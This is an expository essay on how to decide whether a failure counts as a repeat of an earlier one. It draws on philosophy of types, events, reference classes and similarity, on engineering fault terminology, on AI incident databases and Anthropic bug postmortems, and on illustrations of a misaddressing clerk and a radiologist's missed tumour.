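# What counts as the same mistake happening again

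## What it means for a mistake to happen again

A mistake happens again when a new failure is of the same kind as an earlier one. After hospital errors, train accidents, software outages and, lately, misbehaviour by AI systems, the people responsible often promise that the mistake will not happen again. They rarely say which later events would count as the same mistake, and without knowing that, no one can judge the promise. Deciding what counts involves much the same choices whether the mistake was made by a person, a program or a machine-learning model.

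In an invented case, a clerk in an insurance office types 71 instead of 17 in March, and a letter to a customer, Mrs Lind, goes to a stranger's house. Mrs Lind moves in May. In June the clerk writes to her again and copies the address correctly from the office's customer list, but nobody has updated the list, so the letter goes to her old address. The manager, who has now had two calls from Mrs Lind about missing post, thinks the mistake has happened again. The clerk can fairly reply that a typing error and an outdated list are unrelated. They agree on every fact but disagree about whether the mistake was repeated, because each describes "the mistake" differently.

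### Types and tokens

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew the distinction needed here in 1906, with an example from printing. "The" appears about twenty times on a page of English, and someone estimating the length of a book counts those as twenty words, yet the English language has only one word "the". Peirce called the one word a type and each of the twenty inscriptions a token. A token that is an event is a "Single event which happens once". Liebesman's encyclopedia entry *Types and Tokens*, which quotes the passage almost in full, gives the example of a note to a child that reads "remember" once and "homework" three times. If asked how many words the note contains, one could correctly answer two, counting types, or four, counting tokens, because the question doesn't specify which to count.

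A token, such as the March letter going astray, is a single event and cannot recur. "It happened again" therefore always means that another token of some type has occurred, and nobody can check the claim until somebody names the type. Words such as "common" also apply to types. As Liebesman points out, pain is common after surgery, but no single instance of pain is common.

Naming the type matters because every token belongs to many types. The June letter is a wrongly addressed letter, a letter sent from an outdated list, a letter to Mrs Lind, and a thing posted on a Tuesday. It repeats the March event if the type is wrongly addressed letters, but it is the first of its kind if the type is letters sent from an outdated list. Ordinary speech allows types of almost anything, so the events alone don't determine which type is the right one. How broad the type should be is a separate problem.

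### Failures and faults

The manager groups the letters by what went wrong on the outside, the clerk by what produced it. Engineers have separate words for these. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 attempt to write down a shared vocabulary for the field, define a failure as an event: the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the trouble. Between fault and failure they place the "error", a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach the outside. (Everyday usage is looser, and "error" there covers any mistake by a person or a machine.)

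These definitions leave room for dispute. A cause that is "adjudged or hypothesized" depends on who investigates, and a second investigator may name a different one. Deciding what counts as a failure also takes judgment. Avižienis and colleagues concede that a system can meet its written specification and still do something its users find unacceptable, in which case the specification was at fault.

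In the clerk's office, the failure is the letter's arrival at the wrong house. The outdated list is a fault that existed for weeks before the June letter. Avižienis and colleagues would call it dormant during those weeks and active once the clerk used it to write to Mrs Lind. The slip in March also counts as a fault in their scheme, because it was an unintended action by an operator, but unlike the list, it could not misdirect the next letter. If the clerk writes to Mrs Lind every month and nobody corrects the entry, one fault produces a failure every month. Letters can also reach the wrong house because of mistyping, old lists, swapped envelopes or a careless postman, so one kind of failure can come from many faults.

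*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, traces several weeks of complaints about poor answers to three separate bugs. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The second made the models occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English questions, or obvious syntax errors in code. The third corrupted the step in which the system picks the next word. Each bug spoiled many answers, and together they looked like random degradation from the outside.

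The history of the word-picking bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word and added a workaround. In August 2025 they believed they had found the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between operations that should have agreed. They fixed it and removed the workaround. The most probable word then began to disappear again in some cases, because the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. Someone who groups mistakes by failure will say that the December problem returned, while someone who groups them by fault will say that the precision mismatch stayed fixed and a different, dormant fault became active. If an engineer had promised in early August that "this bug" would not come back, the promise would have held for the precision mismatch, but users would still have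 seen the same failure again.

### Reports, events and conditions

To say that a type has a second token, one has to count tokens, but the person counting usually has only reports. Two newspaper articles about one crash are two reports of one event. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI systems, has separated reports from incidents from the start. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes the original design, in which each incident has a number that links all the reports about it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) puts the holdings at over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. A reader who counted press coverage would therefore find many recurrences that never happened.

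The number of failures depends on what is counted, as Anthropic's problems with answer quality in 2025 show. Users sent in many complaints, and the engineers found three bugs. *Model output quality* (2025), a single incident entry on Anthropic's public status page, covers more than one underlying problem, and its first notice refers to an incident opened the week before. The number of bad answers must have been far larger than the number of complaints, incidents or bugs. The company reported only the share of requests affected, and in the worst hour the routing bug alone affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4.

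It can also be hard to tell a continuing condition from a repeated event. The engineering definition helps because it treats a failure as the transition from correct to incorrect service. The period of incorrect service that follows is an outage, which ends when service is restored. A shop's website that goes down on Friday and comes back on Monday has failed once, even if a thousand customers saw the error page over the weekend. If it goes down, comes back and goes down again within an hour, it has failed twice.

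A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, illustrates the transition rule. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a change in March 2026 was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. A user who continued for forty turns could count forty failures, but under the transition rule there was only one, because service to that session never returned to normal. Each further session that sat idle too long began a separate outage.

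However, the rule works only where transitions are visible, and in some of the most serious AI cases they are not. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues report that nobody can say precisely when the troublesome components entered the decision process, and that the end is equally unclear because many children went into foster care. The scandal could be recorded as one incident or as one for each family, and the official definitions do not agree on which is right. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two of them. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as a harm or near-harm "event", while the monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, accepts "an event, circumstance or series of events". The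 OECD can therefore count a series as one incident, and the paper advises researchers to check how each database is constructed before counting anything in it.

Recording every repeat as a new incident can also create too much work for editors. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) imagines that someone reports every misidentification by a facial recognition system at a checkpoint. Editors could not keep up if each became a separate incident, so the paper proposes filing close repeats as "variants" of the first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists among the unsolved problems when a single incident begins and ends, and whether repeat occurrences of the same failure count as one incident or many.

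### When are two events the same event?

Philosophers have put the question in general form, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* sets out the two best-known answers. For Jaegwon Kim an event is an object's having a property at a time, which he writes [*x*, *P*, *t*]. The event exists if and only if *x* has *P* at *t*. Two events are identical on one condition:

[*x*, *P*, *t*] = [*y*, *Q*, *t*′] if and only if *x* = *y*, *P* = *Q* and *t* = *t*′.

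Donald Davidson first held that events are identical if and only if they have exactly the same causes and effects. This test is circular because causes and effects are themselves events, so we can't tell whether two events share them without already knowing which events are the same. Davidson conceded this and instead proposed that events are identical if and only if they occur in the same place at the same time.

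The stock example is Brutus, who killed Caesar by stabbing him. Kim counts two events, because being a stabbing and being a killing are different properties. Davidson counts one, because this stabbing was a killing, even though not every stabbing is. Suppose the insurance clerk's June letter contained medical details, so that posting it to the wrong address also broke the confidentiality rule. Kim would again count two events, and Davidson would count one event with two descriptions. An office that logs each broken rule on its own line counts the way Kim does, and will record more mistakes for the same letters than an office that logs one line per letter, as Davidson would.

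Both answers have awkward results. On Kim's, a man's stroll and his leisurely stroll threaten to become two events, and a careless misaddressing would be a further event beside the misaddressing. Kim replied that the two strolls are different without being entirely distinct, since the leisurely stroll includes the stroll. Davidson's later test has the opposite trouble, and he supplied the example himself: a metal ball grows warmer during the same minute in which it rotates through 35 degrees. The warming and the rotation fill the same place at the same time, so the test merges them, though most people would call them two changes. (His discarded causal test would presumably have kept them apart, since a flame may cause the warming and a push the rotation.)

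In Jonathan Bennett's view, Kim says true things about facts and Davidson says true things about events. That the clerk misaddressed the letter and that the clerk broke the confidentiality rule are two facts about one event in June. An incident log may well record both facts, but it would be wrong to count them as two occurrences.

The dispute matters less for recurrence than one might fear. Kim and Davidson would both count the March letter and the June letter as two events, because they differ in time. They disagree about how many events to count on a single occasion. Neither account helps much with long-lasting conditions. Kim lets *t* be an interval and counts states as events, so the list's being out of date throughout June is one event, and its being out of date in the first week of June is another. The engineers' rule about transitions handles such conditions better. Kim's notation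 does have one practical advantage. He treats the property *P* as the generic event and each [*x*, *P*, *t*] as a token of it, so specifying an event his way also names a type. An event in Davidson's sense falls under many types, with none singled out, so anyone who says "again" has to specify which type they mean.

### One prompt, a hundred runs

The counting problem comes up routinely with language models. A model usually computes a probability for each possible next piece of text (called a "token", though not in Peirce's sense) and then draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. If a tester runs one prompt 100 times and gets 30 wrong answers, that could count as one failure or as thirty.

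The thirty wrong answers are thirty tokens, because each run has its own time, but they belong to one type if the type is "wrong answer to this prompt". The count doesn't show how many faults there are. The thirty answers may all come from one gap in the model's knowledge, which the random draw exposes three times in ten, or they may go wrong in several unrelated ways. Avižienis and colleagues separate solid faults, which an engineer can activate at will, from elusive faults, which nobody can reliably activate. A tester can't tell from a single run which kind they have found.

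When tests are repeated, language models fail some tasks every time and others only occasionally. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which measures how reliably language models operate particle physics software, ran the same prompts under the same settings five times. Of 280 pairings of a model deployment with a task, 231 had the same outcome every time, pass or fail, and 49 changed at least once. Outcomes varied far more over eight runs of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test built on financial auditing. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts. If it had a 69% chance of passing on every attempt at every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about 5% of tasks, but it did so on 44%. It passed 87% of tasks at least once, so it failed 13% every time and had mixed results on the remaining 43%. One wrong answer from this model may therefore come from a task it fails every time or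 from one it usually passes.

Models that pass nearly the same share of single attempts can differ greatly in how consistently they pass the same task. In one test, Kimi K3 passed 29% of single attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 28%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash passed all eight attempts on 18% of tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on almost none.

Some researchers count questions instead of runs, so the total depends on a threshold. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts each multiple-choice question to a small model ten times. It scores the question as right or wrong only if at least nine of the replies agree, and otherwise classes it as unsure. A question that draws the same wrong reply eight times therefore adds eight failures to a count of runs but none to a count of questions. Both counts are valid, but a tester who switches between them from one month to the next can make a repeated mistake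 appear or disappear.

Randomness also weakens the most natural check on a repair, which is to run the prompt again. If a prompt fails on 30% of runs, five fresh runs will all succeed about one time in six even if nobody has repaired anything.

### The form of a non-recurrence claim

A statement that a mistake will not happen again can be checked once it has this form:

> No further failure of type ____ will occur in system ____ over exposure ____ during period ____.

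Exposure means the number of occasions when a failure of that type could have happened, such as letters posted, requests answered or miles driven. Reliability engineers have long asked for something similar. Avižienis and colleagues quote a definition of dependability that concerns how a system performs its tasks "under defined operational and environmental conditions over a defined period of time". The form above adds the type of failure and a count of occasions.

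Public assurances that a mistake won't happen again usually omit most of the details needed to tell what would count as a repeat. In April 2026 users were again complaining of worse answers from Claude, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes, none of them among the bugs of 2025. The company promised to ensure that "similar issues are much less likely to happen again", but did not define "similar". April 2026 was a repeat of the previous summer if the type of mistake is "users notice a drop in quality", but not if it is "requests reach the wrong servers".

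We need to specify the system because the same model can run in several places. The 2025 routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who used only Google's service could have truthfully reported that the bug had almost no effect.

Exposure and period are separate blanks because a month with few failures proves little if hardly anyone used the system, and results from a heavily used month can go out of date. The same bug affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. It affected more after 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, though nobody had changed the bug itself. A count of failures from the middle of the month would have been accurate but given no warning of the increase at the end.

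For the insurance office, a complete claim might be that, before the end of December, the claims department will not send any of its next 2,000 letters to an address that the customer has already reported leaving. The claim would be false if a letter went to Mrs Lind's old house, but not if a clerk typed 71 for 17 in November.

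## Choosing how broad the category is

A non-recurrence claim has a blank for the type of failure, and for any one failure many different types will fit. Suppose that a hospital radiologist, Dr Moreno, is in her first week on the evening shift. Between six and seven o'clock on 6 October she looks at a chest X-ray and misses a small lung tumour behind the collarbone. Five descriptions of the event are all true, and each is broader than the one before:

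1. Dr Moreno misses the tumour on this image between six and seven on 6 October.
2. Dr Moreno misses a lung tumour behind the collarbone on an X-ray.
3. A radiologist misses a lung tumour on an X-ray.
4. Someone misreads a medical image and so misses a disease.
5. Someone makes a diagnostic error.

The list could be much longer, because anyone can narrow a description by adding a detail, such as the make of the screen, or broaden it by dropping one.

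### Types inside types

Type A lies inside type B if every token of A is also a token of B. Every recurrence of A is then also a recurrence of B. If one of Dr Moreno's colleagues overlooks a lung tumour on another patient's X-ray in December, the October mistake has happened again under descriptions 3, 4 and 5, but not under 1 or 2.

So, for the same system, exposure and period, if no mistake in the broader category B recurs, none in the narrower category A does either, but the reverse doesn't hold. A hospital that makes no diagnostic errors all year has also missed no tumours. If Dr Moreno retires, description 2 will never apply there again, but her colleagues may still miss a tumour every week.

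A narrower category of mistake can't contain more failures than the broader category it belongs to, but it can have a higher failure rate. Suppose a hospital's radiologists misread 200 of the year's 10,000 images, or 2%. Only 40 of the images show a tumour behind the collarbone, and the radiologists miss the tumour on 8 of those. The narrower category has far fewer failures, but its rate is 20% if we count only the images on which that failure could have happened.

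Many types also overlap without one containing the other. Some errors on the evening shift are missed tumours and some are not, and radiologists miss tumours in the daytime too. So we can't tell from a month without evening errors whether radiologists missed tumours during the day. We can use the nesting rule to work out what follows once we have chosen a type, but not to decide which type to choose.

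### The reference class problem

The choice of category affects predictions of the next failure. At the start of Dr Moreno's first week of evenings, the hospital wants to know how likely she is to misread an image. In the past year she read 800 images, all in the daytime, and misread 8 (1%). Evening radiologists as a group misread 5%. Both figures are correct, and her next reading belongs both to the class of her own readings and to the class of evening readings. Every event belongs to many classes, and the probability we give it depends on which class we put it in. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

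The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That works well when the classes are nested, but Dr Moreno's readings and evening readings only partly overlap, and nobody has figures for her evening readings. Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could settle such a case and that the only option was to collect data on the overlap. By the end of the week she has read 20 images and misread one. That is 5%, but with so few readings a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The hospital's figure of 2% for all images is accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but it combines different radiologists, hours and parts of the body.

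In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects not just accounts that treat probabilities as frequencies but also the other main accounts, including those that treat them as degrees of belief, unless they offer no guidance about what to expect. He suggested making every probability conditional on a description. "1% given that Dr Moreno is reading" and "5% given that it is evening" are then both true without conflicting. Hájek conceded that a person who has to act on one of these figures still needs to know which one to use.

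Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat the probability for a single patient as a degree of belief. Devanesan replies that this misses the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations should bear on the patient's case.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, are more optimistic about systems that make many predictions at once. They distinguish estimating one individual probability from estimating many together, and argue that scale helps. It might help a hospital, for example, when a forecast based on the radiologist and another based on the hour disagree about 5,000 readings. The hospital can wait for the outcomes and see which forecast came closer, which it can't do for a failure that happens twice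 a year.

### The generality problem

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have met the same difficulty. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The chain of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, so it has no rate of success. Only a type of process can be reliable, and this chain belongs to an unlimited number of types, some very reliable and others hardly reliable at all. It belongs to types such as forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane).

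The types can also be nested, like the descriptions of the X-ray. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, a short summary on PhilPapers, gives a series for the belief that one is looking at a computer. It starts with visual perception, narrows to visual perception under favourable conditions, and then adds "at this very place and time".

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must be principled, so a reliabilist may not pick a type case by case to get the desired verdict. The types it picks must give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. It must also stay true to reliabilism, which rules out types such as "belief based on adequate evidence", because these bring in a different theory of justification. They illustrate the first condition by comparing "the relevant type" of process to "the suitable type" of horse. Someone who says that the suitable type of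 horse wins races, but decides which type that was after each race, has not explained why any horse wins. A hospital does the same thing if it decides after each new error whether it was "similar" to the last.

The best-known proposals come from William Alston, who hoped that psychology would pick out a single type. He argued that a person forming a belief responds to certain features of what they see, and that only one rule from features to beliefs is at work. Conee and Feldman reply with the example of a pot of water that boils at sea level. The event is a case of boiling water at that pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid. All three types are physically real, and physics doesn't single out one as the event's type. Similarly, Smith's response to one leaf shape is part of her broader ability to tell maples from oaks and elms.

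Alston also considered using the narrowest type available, which includes only processes that share every feature that helped cause the belief. This gives each process exactly one type, but it leads to bad verdicts. Suppose Smith recognises an elm from the notches on its leaf because she knows what elms look like. Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the same notches, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elm leaves have that look, so each of these narrow types always leads to a true belief, and Jones's belief would count as justified under the theory. But his method, described more broadly as judging trees by numerology, is unreliable. This matters for predicting failures, because a method with a perfect record under a very narrow description can still fail on the next tree.

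Mark Heller suggested that context supplies the type, and sometimes it does. If Jones says that he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key, and then calls the way he has just started it reliable, we know which types he has in mind. But most conversations don't include such a list. A speaker may also have in mind a type that the event doesn't belong to. Jones may think that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in poor light when she actually recognised its song. A hospital manager might similarly log Dr Moreno's error as fatigue when her screen was faulty.

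Conee and Feldman conclude that the generality problem looks insoluble, and later attempts to solve it have not ended the dispute. Juan Comesaña proposed that a theory of what makes a belief based on certain evidence would also identify the right type of belief-forming process. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that this proposal fails and leads reliabilism to new wrong verdicts. Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not just reliabilism.

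People who predict failures have a somewhat easier problem than reliabilists, who must assign each belief to one type of process because the belief is either justified or not. A hospital can publish separate rates for missed tumours, evening errors and all misread images, and each can be correct. But if it promises that "the" mistake will not recur, it has to choose which category it means.

### Why similarity does not pick the type

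In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that similarity does not settle whether two events are repetitions of the same thing. His argument counts against the natural suggestion that a failure repeats an earlier one if the two are similar enough. Two performances of a symphony may sound very different, but they are performances of the same work because both comply with the score. A person who hits a tennis ball against a barn door twice may make quite different movements each time. Someone who has just swatted a fly and is told to do that again may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the movement. Goodman adds that we need at least part of a theory before we can know whether we have repeated an experiment.

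Goodman also points out that similarity depends on who is comparing. At an airport check-in desk, a spectator may group bags by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Goodman therefore calls "is similar to" "little more than a blank to be filled". We can fill it by saying in what respect two things are similar, but then the word "similar" adds nothing. To say that two errors are similar in being missed tumours is only to say that both are missed tumours.

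Counting shared properties can't measure how similar two things are unless we first choose which properties matter. Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that if every property counts equally, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

The proof is short for four objects. Take two missed tumours, T1 and T2, a missed fracture, F, and a letter sent to the wrong patient, L. A class is any selection from the four, and we treat membership of a class as a property. Each object is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible classes, including the empty one. To count those that contain both T1 and T2, put these two in and decide freely about F and L. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 classes:

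- {T1, T2}
- {T1, T2, F}
- {T1, T2, L}
- {T1, T2, F, L}

Now count the classes that contain both T1 and L. With these two in, we decide freely about T2 and F, and again there are four:

- {T1, L}
- {T1, T2, L}
- {T1, F, L}
- {T1, T2, F, L}

The same reasoning works for any pair, so any two of the objects share exactly four properties. The tumour that Dr Moreno missed therefore has as much in common with a misdirected letter as with another missed tumour. With *n* objects, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, with one factor of 2 for each of the other *n* − 2 objects.

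Every pair of failures is still equally similar if we also count the properties they don't share. Of the 16 classes, four contain both T1 and T2, four contain only T1, four contain only T2, and four contain neither. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, divides the number of properties two objects share by the number that at least one of them has. For any two of our four failures, that is 4 out of 12, or one third, and the result is the same for any pair in any finite collection.

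An obvious objection is that {T1, L} is not a real property, because "being either the first missed tumour or the misdirected letter" is an artificial label, and we should leave such labels out. Blumson takes this objection seriously but finds that several principled ways of excluding them fail. If we keep only the properties that something actually has, we lose only the empty class, and each pair still shares 4 of 12 properties. If we keep only the most specific properties, each object has one of its own and no two share any, so every pair has a resemblance of zero. He argues that David Armstrong's influential theory, which allows combinations of properties joined by "and" but none formed with "or" or "not", has the same result.

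Blumson's own solution is to give some properties more weight than others, according to how natural or important they are. Suppose we give a weight of one to "missed tumour", {T1, T2}, and to "misread image", {T1, T2, F}, and zero to everything else. The two tumours then score two, a tumour and the fracture score one, and a tumour and the letter score zero. Most people would expect this order, but we got it by choosing the weights. If the complaints office gives weight only to "the patient complained", and the patients behind T1 and L were the two who did, T1 is most like the letter. Goodman had already considered weighting by importance, and objected that importance is "a highly volatile matter" that changes with context and interest. Blumson shows that weighting properties lets us compare similarity, but we still need to know where the weights should come from.

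### Green, grue and the next case

For prediction, the weights should favour properties that are likely to continue. Goodman argues that past cases alone can't tell us which those are. In his example, an emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a set time, say midnight on New Year's Eve, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so we seem to have exactly as much evidence that the next one will be grue as that it will be green. But if nobody examines the next emerald until January, these predictions conflict, because it would have to be blue to be grue.

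The same problem arises for a run without failures. Call a reading "corrong" if a radiologist makes it before midnight on New Year's Eve and it is correct, or makes it later and it is wrong. If the hospital retrains its radiologists in October and they make no errors for the rest of the year, all their readings in that period are both correct and corrong. If they continue to make correct readings, they will read correctly in January, but if they continue to make corrong ones, they will get every image wrong. The record up to New Year's Eve fits both predictions, so it can't be the reason nobody would take the second one seriously.

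Many people reply that "grue" is defective because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered that this depends on which words we start from. A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before midnight and it is blue, or if no one does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before midnight, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a time. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem about how conclusions depend on the language we state them in.

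Goodman's solution was that we should project the predicates that people have often projected in the past, which he called entrenched. "Green" has a long history of use in predictions and "grue" has none. Goodman (1984) concluded more generally that a valid induction needs "right categorization". He wrote that a category is neither true nor false, but the wrong one makes an induction invalid even if its conclusion happens to be true. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, a 1965 article, argues that entrenchment also fails to separate good predicates from bad ones.

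Even if the theory worked for emeralds, it would be a cautious guide to classifying failures because it favours categories already in use. In a hospital, the most entrenched categories are the ones printed on the incident form. If someone noticed that most of the missed tumours came from a single new scanner, that category would have little history, but it might predict the next errors better than any on the form. Goodman did allow a new predicate to inherit some standing from related older ones, and "errors from one machine" is related to many. How much it should inherit in a particular case is still a matter of judgment.

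### Natural kinds and clusters with a mechanism

Quine (1969) answered the puzzle differently, arguing that the predicates suitable for prediction are those true of all and only the things of a kind. We expect the next emerald to be green because green emeralds form a kind and grue ones do not. Quine admitted that the notions of kind and similarity were scientifically dubious, so the problem becomes what makes something a kind.

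One answer is that some kinds are natural, meaning they exist whether or not anyone classifies by them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, essentialists believe that such a kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for belonging to it. Gold might be an example, since anything made of atoms with 79 protons is gold and nothing else is. It would be hard to find such an essence for missed tumours.

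Richard Boyd's theory is more promising for mistakes. He holds that a kind can be a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together, and that a member need not have every property. Philosophers call these homeostatic property clusters. Diseases are a plausible example. Two patients with coronary heart disease may have different symptoms, but they are more alike medically than either is to a patient with multiple sclerosis, and the underlying disease explains why. In *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), Boyd extends the approach to social kinds that matter in explanation or induction.

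Suppose many of the hospital's evening errors share three features: the tumour is small, the radiologist is in the last two hours of a shift, and she looks at the image for less than half a minute. If tiredness causes these features to occur together, the errors form a cluster of the kind Boyd describes. Finding two of the features in a new error then gives us some reason to expect the third. We can also predict that the errors will continue while shifts remain long, but may not if the hospital shortens them. A theory of this sort explains what is wrong with "corrong", since no known mechanism would make good radiologists fail exactly at midnight.

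Philosophers disagree about how widely the theory applies. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, report that it is becoming the received view in the philosophy of science but object that it neglects many of the kinds scientists use. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that being a homeostatic property cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind, though he still uses such clusters to explain what some natural kinds consist in. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomes the clusters but resists extending the idea of natural kinds to classifications of people. His reservation matters here if radiologists start taking breaks or describing their errors differently once they learn that the hospital is counting "tired errors".

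Even where a cluster is real, its mechanism need not settle how broad the type should be. Long shifts cause tiredness, a staff shortage causes the long shifts, and a tight budget may cause the shortage. Each step picks out a broader set of errors, and each may be a genuine mechanism. If two mechanisms can produce the same cluster, some philosophers would split it in two, while others accept one kind with several mechanisms. Conee and Feldman met the same trouble with Alston's appeal to natural kinds, since a single act of seeing is an electrochemical process, an organic one, a perceptual one and a visual one. Boyd gives us a good reason to reject categories that no mechanism supports, but usually more than one remains. (Grouping failures by cause has further difficulties of its own.)

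### Letting the purpose decide

Some philosophers think we shouldn't look for one right category. In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) agrees with Goodman that there are only "relevant" kinds. He argues that "natural" is a poor word for musical works, psychological experiments and types of machinery, and that it suggests a priority these kinds lack, because they come from habit and tradition or are devised for a new purpose. Conee and Feldman similarly argue that a narrow explanation may be more useful for one purpose and a broad one for another.

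On this view, the five descriptions of the X-ray suit different decisions. A supervisor deciding whether to retrain Dr Moreno needs something like description 2. A hospital deciding whether to have a second radiologist check every chest X-ray needs description 3, because it doesn't matter who missed the tumour. An insurer setting next year's premium needs description 5, since a patient may claim compensation for any diagnostic error.

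People with different purposes can reasonably choose different types for the same event, and a purpose rules out types that don't help with the decision at hand. But a type that suits the purpose may still predict poorly. The supervisor may have excellent reasons to ask about Dr Moreno and still learn little from her record, because 20 evening readings are too few or because the screen is the cause. Some purposes, such as wanting a low count of repeats, also conflict with accuracy.

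When the purpose is to predict further failures, the hospital can test candidate categories against its own records. It could calculate error rates from January to June by radiologist, by shift and by scanner, use each set of rates to forecast which readings would go wrong from July to December, and compare the forecasts with what happened. If the rates by shift gave the best forecasts, the hospital would have a reason to plan around shifts that didn't depend on anyone's sense of what is similar. The result would hold only while conditions stayed much the same, and a new scanner could change it. The test also compares only the categories that someone thought to try. If nobody recorded which screen each radiologist used, the hospital couldn't test "errors made on the faulty screen", even if that category would have predicted later errors well.

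## Grouping failures by how they look

The simplest way to choose a type is surface grouping, which treats failures as the same when they look the same from outside. Someone decides which observable features to record, a rule reduces each record to a short signature, and failures with equal signatures count as the same. If a delivery firm records only the item and what went wrong with it, a parcel delayed on Monday by a flat tyre and another delayed on Thursday by a lost key are the same failure, because both have the signature "parcel, late".

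Two people who apply the rule to the same record will get the same answer, but someone still has to choose the features. A signature with too much detail leads to over-splitting, which counts failures with the same source as several types, so real repeats look new. A signature with too little detail leads to over-merging, which counts failures with different sources as one type, so new failures look like repeats.

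### Phenotypes of human error

In 1993 the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel borrowed two words from genetics to classify erroneous actions. An action's phenotype is how it visibly departs from a plan, and its genotype is the cause. Hollnagel argued that existing classifications worked poorly because they relied on subjective evidence, which inevitably mixes what happened with why. An observer can establish that a nurse skipped a step without knowing whether she forgot it or had never learned it.

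*A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) lists Hollnagel's nine simplest phenotypes, each of which an observer can detect from a single action. The invented examples below concern a clerk who has to look up an address, print a letter, check it, seal the envelope and have it ready for the four o'clock collection.

| Phenotype | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature start | Starting an action too early | Printing before the morning update of the address list |
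| Delayed start | Starting an action too late | Starting to print at five o'clock |
| Premature finish | Finishing an action too soon | Checking only the first page |
| Delayed completion | Finishing an action too late | Still sealing envelopes when the van leaves |
| Omission | Not performing an action | Never checking the letter |
| Jump forward | Performing an action that belongs later | Sealing the envelope before checking the letter |
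| Jump backward | Performing an earlier action again | Looking up the address again after printing and checking |
| Repetition | Repeating the last action | Printing the letter twice in a row |
| Intrusion | Performing an unplanned action | Enclosing a leaflet that the customer should not get |

These combine to form more complex phenotypes. In a reversal, a person swaps two neighbouring actions. In a capture, part of another routine intrudes, as when the clerk starts filling in a payment form halfway through a letter.

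Hollnagel also described a trade-off between precision and meaningfulness, which the two levels help to explain. An observer with a copy of the plan can identify an omission precisely, but learns little from it. A capture is more informative because it shows which routine took over. But the observer has to watch several actions and decide that they belong together to recognise a capture, and another observer might see only unrelated intrusions.

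The scheme separates the two letters to Mrs Lind that the insurance manager grouped together. In March the clerk typed 71 instead of 17, which was a reversal. In June the clerk carried out every planned action in the right order, and the only erroneous action was an omission by whoever should have updated the address list. Mrs Lind, who knows only that her post went to the wrong house, would describe both failures the same way. Hollnagel also groups failures by how they look, but he looks at the staff's actions rather than the letters.

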